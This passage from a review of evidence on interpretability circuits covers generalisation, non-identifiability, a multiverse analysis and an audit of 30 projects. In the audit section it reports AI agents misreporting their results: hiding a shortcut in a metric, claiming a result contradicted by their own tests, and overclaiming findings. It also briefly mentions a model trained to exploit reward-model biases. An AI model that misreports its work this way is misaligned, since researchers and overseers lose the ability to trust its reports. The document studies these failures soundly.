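The original circuit predicted "Mary" more strongly than the full model did because of how the test ablates the rest of the model. The circuit's heads for detecting repetition receive input only from the second "John", because no other repeated word mattered on the original prompts. The test replaces the paths from all other words with averages, so these heads receive no signal that "Mary" is repeated too. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the later "John" and the later "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the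 isolated circuit, which helps to suppress the wrong answer.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found all 26 original heads again, with all 110 of their edges. The DoubleIO circuit had 10 more edges, from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit had another 10 from the third. The search started from the original circuit, which favours reuse, but they also checked the model's other heads and found no new name movers worth adding.

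They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but less so for the published algorithm, which doesn't include how the model selects which of two repeated names to suppress. The researchers found one clue, a head that attends mostly to whichever name came first, and left the rest of the explanation to future work. The variants also keep the original sentence and add only a few words. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs, so good results on these two variants do not extend to every IOI prompt.

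### Other wordings and formats

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each variant, they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from another variant performed worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The last column counts the two directions of transfer between each pair of variants separately.

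| Task | Pairs | Both directions work | One works | Neither works | Single transfers that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 48% |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 | 62% |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 | 63% |

In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. This task supplies three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. Rai and colleagues emphasise that fewer than half of the pairs transfer both ways, but most individual transfers succeed. Their threshold also counts any loss larger than the noise as a failure, whether or not it matters in practice. Some losses were large, however. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about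 the eighth.

Mixing more kinds of prompt into the discovery set doesn't show whether the model uses one mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues built a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all its edges were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have concluded that the model used the same mechanism for both tasks.

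Results on grammar are more favourable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a subject-verb agreement circuit that works on other templates, natural sentences and 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs. It also works after most changes to one template, but not when an adverb is added before the verb. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between agreement circuits for two groups of templates, but they searched for circuits one prompt at a time, so a single larger circuit could still cover both groups.

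Bayat Makou and colleagues also found broad transfer when they varied how common the words in copying prompts were. Their 75 circuits from five Pythia models had different edges for rare and common words, but the edges specific to one group of words generally helped on the others too. A core of edges found in most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters. The same tests detected the known difference between copying and recall in six of their small cue-controlled transformers. The main result is still narrow, because only the vocabulary changed and every prompt used the same copying task.

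*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) made larger changes when testing circuits that distinguish living things from objects. The circuits transferred in two set-ups, except for one case in Qwen, where accuracy fell to 33%. They did not transfer in a third set-up, which changed both the sentence openings and the expected completions, even though the full models could often still do the task. The circuits therefore captured only part of how the models handle animacy.

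When a circuit fails to carry over, the model may be failing too. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) identified circuits on sums written in digits and checked whether models used them for sums in three verbal formats. When a model did not use the numeric circuit, it almost always got the verbal problem wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a right answer. Researchers testing transfer therefore have to report the full model's performance alongside the circuit's, so that readers can distinguish an incomplete circuit, as in the animacy study, from a limit on what the model can do.

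Successful transfer can also mislead, because some heads may be necessary for everything the model does. An earlier study found that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, while circuits made of individual neurons are more specific. The reuse of all 26 IOI heads would therefore be stronger evidence of a common mechanism if an unrelated task did not also use many of them.

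### Across training and model size

Tigges and colleagues asked whether circuits found in a small, fully trained model also describe that model earlier in training, or larger models. The Pythia models suit this question because their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each one over 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers ran EAP-IG on these checkpoints for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

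Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while task performance held up. To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the IOI circuit. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced that step. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly steady. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. Larger models also scored highly.

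The circuit's general outline carried over between models better than its details. Pythia-160m did not use the heads that detect duplicate tokens, while the larger models did. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name. Circuits in larger models had more components and changed less during training, although the bootstrap results had suggested that circuits were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small.

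This is good evidence that the IOI account wasn't specific to one checkpoint, but it comes from a test for types of head that earlier work had already named. A score of 50% leaves room for mechanisms that nobody was looking for. The detailed analysis covered only IOI, using 70 prompts, and all the models came from one family with the same training data. Tigges and colleagues say that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may well behave differently.

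### Examples within a study

After choosing a task, a researcher can still select the examples that make a component look interpretable. A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 words in a collection of text, and the 20 strongest cases are all about dogs. Those 20 are 0.2% of the cases, and the other 9,980 might have nothing to do with dogs.

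Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often suggested a simple concept, but the concept changed when the researchers took sentences from a different collection of text. Each collection covered only a narrow part of English, so a pattern could hold within one collection and still describe the neuron poorly. More top examples from the same collection would not have exposed the problem. Researchers need to examine sentences from other collections and from the neuron's whole range of activation.

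Selecting only prompts that the model answers correctly creates a different problem. Rai and colleagues take the usual precaution of studying each model only on tasks it does reasonably well. Dropping the individual prompts it gets wrong goes further. The circuit then describes only the model's successes, and its faithfulness score can't show whether it would reproduce the mistakes. The arithmetic study kept the problems that models got wrong, and without them it could not have linked use of the numeric circuit to correct answers. Analysts who filter prompts should at least report how many they removed and test the finished circuit on them.

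### Disclosed selection in Anthropic's case studies

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, were open about selecting their examples. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

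"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". It describes the published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. This precaution did not affect which prompts reached the paper.

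Readers can infer from the figure of a quarter that a typical prompt would probably have produced a less satisfying graph than the ones in the paper. The figure is not a success rate for prompts in general, because Lindsey and colleagues chose which prompts to try and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They also say that the share is hard to quantify precisely.

Their claims mostly stay within these limits, because they present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist. In one example, Claude chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, but they report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Claude does not always plan, or the method missed some of the planned words. The example therefore supports "Claude sometimes plans its rhymes", but a claim about how often would need a defined sample of poems and an estimate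 of how many plans the method misses.

Elsewhere, the paper does report a rate on a defined sample. It examines a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. A feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but on only 1 of the same 100 without that layout.

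## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Two research groups can disclose all their choices, study the same kind of network, and still publish different accounts of how it works. One group may be wrong, but the two may also have described different parts of one mechanism, or the evidence may fit several mechanisms equally well. In the last two cases, looking for mistakes in either paper will not settle the dispute.

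### Two accounts of the same small networks

Networks trained on group operations are a well-documented case. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged, each element must have one that undoes it, and the way a series of combinations is bracketed must not affect the result. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group called S5, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers train a network with one hidden layer to take two elements, x and y, and output their combination, x ⋆ y. S5 gives only 14,400 possible inputs and mathematicians understand the group completely, so there should be less room for dispute about how the network works than there is with a language model.

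Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation gives each element a matrix, ρ, such that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network finds the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z:

score(z) = tr(ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one of S5's representations, it equals the number of cards left in place minus one. If z is the right answer, combining x ⋆ y with the reverse of z leaves all five cards in place, which gives the maximum score of 4. Chughtai and colleagues derived the algorithm from the networks' weights and outputs, and report that ablations confirmed it.

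Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture but described a different algorithm. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In Stander and colleagues' account, each neuron responds to a simple property, such as whether x ⋆ y sends card a to position b. The rearrangements with this property form a coset. The neuron's inputs from x and y cancel when x ⋆ y has the property. When x ⋆ y lacks it, the neuron can fire and raise the scores of all answers that also lack it, so the network reaches the right answer by elimination.

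The two algorithms are hard to tell apart, and in a simplified version no test of the outputs could distinguish them. Suppose there is one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of card and position, and every neuron that should fire does so with equal strength. The right answer has five of the 25 properties, so 20 neurons fire, and all of them support it. An answer that agrees with the right one on m cards gets 15 + m votes, while its trace score is m − 1. The two scores always differ by 16, and adding a constant to every score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

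The evidence from inside the networks did not show which account was right either, because Wu and colleagues found both of the reported patterns in every network they examined. Each neuron's weights were built from the entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and were also roughly constant on cosets. Both accounts also had gaps. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the coset account allowed many different sets of weights, some of which would perform badly.

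Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with causal interventions and found no evidence against it. Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence for the account, even though the interventions could have revealed a wrong explanation.

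Wu and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors, and multiplying by any of the matrices only swaps these vectors around. For S5 there can be five of them, one for each card. The circuit uses every ordered pair of vectors, b and b′:

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

Here a is a fixed direction and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Because the matrices only permute the vectors, the score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, which is the identity element exactly when z is correct. When z is correct, the pairs that would lower the score most are those where b and b′ are the same vector, and the ReLU term is zero for these pairs.

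Both earlier patterns follow from this structure, and Wu and colleagues prove that any single set of neuron weights with both patterns must have it. The structure also explains why networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. A minimal circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A good explanation should lead to a high minimum without the program having to try every input. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the program based on the coset explanation gave a minimum of 0% every time. The program based on the new explanation gave minimums near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, with an average of 50.4%, and took about a third as long as trying every input.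 Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the new explanation, for example by leaving out some pairs of vectors.

The reconciliation is therefore partial, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all 100 had the same architecture and task. They also warn against treating a guarantee of 0% as a refutation, because the program may have used the coset account too pessimistically. They made progress because the weights contained information that neither group had used. The problem is harder when several explanations remain after researchers have used all the available information.

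### When several explanations pass every test

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers, for example, the individual numbers are not identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is non-identifiable if at least one incompatible explanation meets the same criteria equally well. They count two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

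They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

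Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. An assignment of steps to neurons got a perfect score if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the neurons. They found 159 assignments with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

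The total of 45,702 explanations probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. The search counted every circuit that worked, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But this objection doesn't apply to the finding that two different algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the least sparse circuits to keep the search manageable.

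Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Combining any one of these with all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

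Adding prompts reduces sampling noise but does not resolve non-identifiability. Suppose a model has two pathways, and either one alone produces the right answer on every prompt. Two circuits that each contain only one of these pathways would both have perfect faithfulness, and no number of prompts would distinguish them.

A discovery algorithm might even return the left pathway every time, because it always tests the right pathway first and finds that pathway removable. The result would be stable, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model uses only the left pathway. Bootstrap tests cannot detect this error. The analyst would have to change the search order, or ablate the left pathway and check whether the behaviour survives.

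Whether uniqueness matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Either pathway may be enough to predict or control the model's output. Uniqueness matters more for understanding how the model works, and for removing a behaviour completely, since disabling one pathway would leave the other intact. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest testing explanations in several complementary ways and using stricter causal criteria, which would require researchers to justify leaving components out.

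### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

The toy experiments show that the same behaviour can have more than one explanation, but they don't measure how much a conclusion about a language model depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale measured this in August 2026 with a multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. He took the options for each analytic choice from published software and combined them into a grid of specifications, each a complete set of choices.

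| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score edges | 7, of which 1 did not run |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Corrupted prompts | 4, for the five ablations that use them |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

The full grid had 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale preregistered the study by publishing the plan and success thresholds before the main run. He also wrote an abstract for each possible outcome in advance, so that he could not present either as a surprise.

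A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and the part of the model it mostly occupied, such as "late layers, sparse". Mahale had in mind the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems, where two competent analysts should file compatible descriptions. He then computed how often two specifications led to different claims:

disagreement = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

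Here n is the number of specifications that led to a particular claim, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum is over all the claims. Because nine different claims occurred, disagreement could be at most about 89%.

| Held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
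| Scoring objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, and most pairs still disagree even when the evaluation metric is fixed. Fixing the seed makes almost no difference, which suggests that sampling noise adds little disagreement beyond what the other choices cause. Noise could still cause disagreement if analysts agreed on everything else.

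The circuits had even less in common than the claims did. The median pair shared 4% of its edges, and the mean overlap was 14%. This is far above chance but still looks like very poor agreement.

### How much circuit size explains

The median overlap between Mahale's circuits is 4%, mostly because the circuits differ so much in size. They range from 10 to 10,000 edges. Based on his counts of circuits at each size, in about 47% of pairs one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% whichever edges the methods chose.

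Circuit size also affects the claims, partly because the claims mention it. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) described a large circuit mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a small circuit mostly in late layers. Mahale says the two contradict each other, and they would if they were claims about a whole model. But a large circuit centred on the early layers can contain a small one centred on the late layers, so both claims could accurately describe the same mechanism at different cut-offs.

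Mahale also reports a comparison that weakens his headline result. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement falls to 27.5%, or 27.1% if the claim mentions only the layers. Both figures are still above the 20% threshold he set in advance. Random circuits of matching sizes disagree in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits are more stable than chance. When he pooled all sizes, the discovered circuits had looked less stable than random ones (73.2% disagreement against 67.7%).

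However, the 27.5% can also understate disagreement, because about 40% of the same-size pairs involve circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and these all led to the same claim. Among the smaller circuits, the kind researchers usually want to describe, Mahale's figures imply disagreement of about 45%, compared with 70% for random circuits. This advantage over random circuits comes from the smallest sizes. A random circuit with 1,000 edges touches every component in the model, so it always gives the same claim, while discovered circuits of that size disagree in 51% of pairs.

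Holding size fixed also changes the question, because circuit size depends on the analyst's choices. Two analysts writing separate reports might well choose different sizes, and 73.2% estimates how often their statements would differ across this grid. The same-size figures are more useful for judging whether the analysts had found different mechanisms.

The discarded specifications are another limitation. The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 8,279 cases, or 52.3% of those that ran, and the losses were very uneven:

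| Evaluation metric | Specifications kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Mahale planned for each metric to account for a quarter of the results, but comprehensiveness accounted for 52%. It also accounted for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric, so the 59.4% figure mostly describes disagreement among analysts who all use comprehensiveness. Analysts who all use logit difference could agree much more or much less.

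Many of the circuits also did not work. At the smallest sizes, accuracy was about 51%, roughly what guessing between "Mary" and "John" would give, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. Each setting was defensible on its own, but few researchers would publish a circuit that could not do the task. Restricting the multiverse to circuits that pass a basic performance check would give a better estimate of how much published claims might vary.

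Mahale calls his figure a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation. But adding methods could also lower the figure, since it is the average disagreement over pairs and would fall if the new methods mostly gave the most common claim. The study is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m with 924 discovery runs, including the criteria for success, but had not run it when the preprint came out. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

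### Different edges, similar behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with low overlap often do the same thing, which would make the low overlap matter less. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. They ran ACDC separately on prompts from four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, and on a mixed control. A researcher who compared only the circuits' edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The paper's term for this false appearance is "phantom specialisation".

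Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 depending on the model. Repeated runs on one band also gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. Yet across the models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another run averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two edges can carry the same information, ACDC removes one and keeps the other, as with the left and right pathways above. A small difference between two sets of prompts can change which edge it keeps, even though the model does the same thing on both sets.

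To test whether the differences had a function, they started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added edges they describe as specific to one band, and compared how much these helped on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band

In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency among the five models was 81%. If the edges belonged to a mechanism for one band, they should have helped much less on the others.

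This measure may overstate how widely the band-specific edges help. In all five models, the gain on the same band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. This suggests that the test added back every edge outside the core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would probably help on other bands. Comparing complete circuits avoids this problem. In the four larger models, they had an average accuracy of 0.88 to 0.96 on their own bands and 0.86 to 0.95 on the others.

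One sizeable difference doesn't show in these averages. On the rarer words in Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the more common words scored 71.7%, while circuits found on the rarer words averaged about 83%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That could well be right, but it means the smaller circuits were not fully interchangeable with the larger ones.

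The same tests did detect the difference between copying and recall in the small cue-controlled transformers. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. Results for subject-verb agreement in the five Pythia models resembled the copying results, with transfer efficiencies of 94–99%.

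Two circuits can be equally accurate and still perform different computations. To support the claim that the computation is the same, Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the full model's internal activations between prompts, both within and between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, and almost equally often within and between bands. This is good evidence that these models represent the result in the same way for rare and common words, but because the swaps used the full model, they don't test each circuit's internal steps. The researchers also acknowledge that their evidence does not establish whether the model contains several independent pathways or a single redundant pathway from which ACDC picks different edges.

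### What a kappa of 0.015 shows

Mahale anticipated the objection that his circuits might be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. He therefore checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On average, two circuits agreed (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts, but chance alone would have produced about 59.7% agreement, and kappa was only 0.015. Knowing that one circuit got a prompt right therefore barely helps predict whether another did. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

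Kappa can be zero even when two circuits both do the task well. Suppose each gets 95% of prompts right and their mistakes are unrelated. They are then both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of prompts, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. The circuits therefore don't compute identical functions, since identical functions would fail on the same prompts. But the failures could come from small differences on borderline prompts while the main mechanism is the same.

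Bayat Makou and colleagues report the same measures for their own circuits. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. Kappa was close to zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. By Mahale's reasoning, two circuits found by the same method on the same kind of prompt would not be interchangeable, and circuits from different bands would be more alike than circuits from the same band. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't distinguish Mahale's circuits from those that transferred well in the copying study. But it is evidence against Bayat Makou and colleagues' strongest wording, that different circuits "implement the same computation", if that means giving the same answer on every prompt.

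The failed circuits also lower Mahale's figure, because two circuits that answer at random should agree no more often than chance. They don't fully explain it, since kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%. The choice of test prompts may also contribute, because kappa is meaningful only if both circuits answer the same prompts. Mahale's seeds select different prompts, and in a balanced grid only about one pair in ten would share both a seed and a prompt variant. The other pairs would need a common test set, and he does not mention one when describing the measure. Without one, kappa would be close to zero for most pairs, however similar the circuits were.

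The two studies do not measure the same thing:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying | GPT-2 small, IOI |
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Mostly the analyst's settings |
| Range of circuit sizes | Band averages within 27% of each other in each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Mean overlap | 0.37 to 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Circuit accuracy | 80–97% in the four larger models | About 51% to 95%, depending on size |
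| Main functional test | Accuracy on other circuits' prompts | Agreement on individual prompts |

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits found with the same method and settings can differ in many edges and still do a task about equally well. This is a reason not to infer different mechanisms from the low overlap between Mahale's circuits, but it doesn't show that they share a mechanism. His claims still changed with the settings, which would matter to anyone who relied on a single analysis, whatever the mechanism.

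A direct test would score circuits from Mahale's grid that are similar in size and can do the task, using the same set of prompts for each. It would then add the edges found in only one circuit to the edges that all of them share. If the added edges helped only on prompts where their own circuit had scored well, that would be evidence of different mechanisms. If they also helped on prompts where the other circuits had scored well, the disagreement would look more like the redundancy in the copying task.

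## Rerunning and auditing published work

Most of the studies so far took a published circuit and changed part of the analysis. They assumed that the original code ran, that it produced the numbers in the paper, and that the conclusions followed from those numbers. Peer reviewers often lack the time to check any of this, so they mostly judge the text. Some recent projects have tried to check these assumptions, partly by using AI agents.

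### An agent reruns 30 projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a language model write and run code. MechEvalAgent checks a project's plan, code, data and report against a pass-or-fail checklist that covers coherence (whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree), reproducibility (whether the code runs and a second attempt gives the same results) and generalisability (whether the finding extends to another model, dataset or task). A fresh session of the model makes the second attempt without seeing the report, so it can't copy the reported conclusions.

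Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them. Ten of these tried to replicate a known result, such as the IOI circuit, and ten investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten projects. Across the whole sample, 28 projects (93.3%) failed at least one reproducibility check, 24 (80%) failed at least one coherence check, and three (10%) failed at least one generalisability check. These are not failure rates for published papers, since most of the projects came from AI agents.

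The scoring rule also pushes the rates up. The system evaluated each project three times, and a single failure in any of the three counted. Ten reproducibility checks applied to every project, which gives 30 chances to fail. If a flawless project had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each time, and these errors were independent, it would fail at least once 79% of the time. The individual checks are more informative:

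| Problem | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| No error bars or other measure of uncertainty for key results | 80.0% |
| Some code stops with an error | 73.3% |
| Some code does not correctly carry out the described computation | 66.7% |
| Some code repeats other code without adding anything | 63.3% |
| Numbers from the rerun differ by more than 5% | 36.7% |
| Plan and code do not match | 23.3% |
| A key choice or conclusion lacks justification | 23.3% |
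| The rerun leads to a different conclusion | 3.3% |

Faulty code was common, but only one project reached a different conclusion when the system reran it. Some of the failures were also minor, such as repeated blocks of code, which don't make a result harder to reproduce. Bai and colleagues add that the agents often ran into an error and fixed it in the next block, and the 73.3% seems to include such cases.

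The 36.7% is more worrying, although 5% is a tight limit for any number that depends on a random sample of prompts. In bootstrap experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the IOI circuit's error had a standard deviation of about a quarter of its average, so a rerun with new prompts could easily miss a 5% limit without anything being wrong.

The generalisability checks were lenient because the system could try up to three alternative models or datasets and needed only one working example to pass. The human reviewers considered some of these tests too shallow, such as checking only whether the early layers did a similar job in another model. The 10% failure rate therefore doesn't conflict with the frequent transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found under a stricter test.

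### The human-written projects

Bai and colleagues do not report separately how many of the ten human-written projects failed at least one check, but their other figures narrow this down. Only two of all 30 projects passed every reproducibility check, so at least eight human-written projects failed one. In total, 24 projects failed at least one coherence check. All 20 agent projects and four human-written ones failed the check for measures of uncertainty, which accounts for all 24, so the other six human-written projects passed every coherence check.

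The human projects passed 78.9% of checks on average, compared with 75.0% for the agents' replications and 75.7% for their open-ended projects. All three projects with a generalisability failure were written by humans. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that worked with only one model architecture.

Two of the human repositories had missing or broken code when Bai and colleagues examined them in January 2026. One, for a paper on erasing concepts from language models, had no code for two evaluations, which tested whether the erased concept could still be read from the model's activations and whether attacks could bring it back. The other was for a study of how models track what characters in a story believe. One of its notebooks would not open because the file lacked a closing bracket. The bracket can be fixed in a few minutes, but a researcher who wanted to repeat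 the missing evaluations would have to rewrite them from the paper's description and might make different choices.

Ten repositories are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, and most of them were not for finding circuits. For example, one contained code for editing facts in a model and another for analyzing a chess-playing network. The study is therefore better evidence about interpretability code in general than about circuit papers.

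### Conclusions that did not match the results

One agent replicating a published circuit for completing three-letter acronyms reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had computed the metric on only the first 20 examples and did not mention this in its report, while the rerun used the whole dataset as instructed. All three evaluations caught the discrepancy, but the human reviewer missed it. The shortcut made the circuit look worse, so this was not favourable selection, but a different first 20 examples could have made it look better, and readers could not have known this from the report.

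In another project, an agent looked for the IOI circuit and wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But in the agent's own test, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which means it had almost no preference between the two names and leaned slightly towards the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding and reported it despite its own results.

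This appears to be the only project of the 30 whose stated conclusions contradicted its recorded results outright, but seven failed the broader check of whether their conclusions were justified. In one of the seven, an agent claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The agents had no publication at stake, so pressure to publish, the usual explanation when people overclaim, doesn't apply to them.

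Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects by hand with the same checklist, one reviewer per project, taking 2.2 hours on average. Bai and colleagues report that the system found 67 of the reviewers' 87 failures, plus 51 that the reviewers missed. The paper's charts imply somewhat different counts, with 69 of 86 found, plus 68 more. Repeated code probably accounts for a quarter to a third of the extra failures, because the system often marked it as redundant when the reviewers did not.

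The reviewers also caught things the system missed. For example, one agent reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average across the whole task, but the number came from a single translation task.

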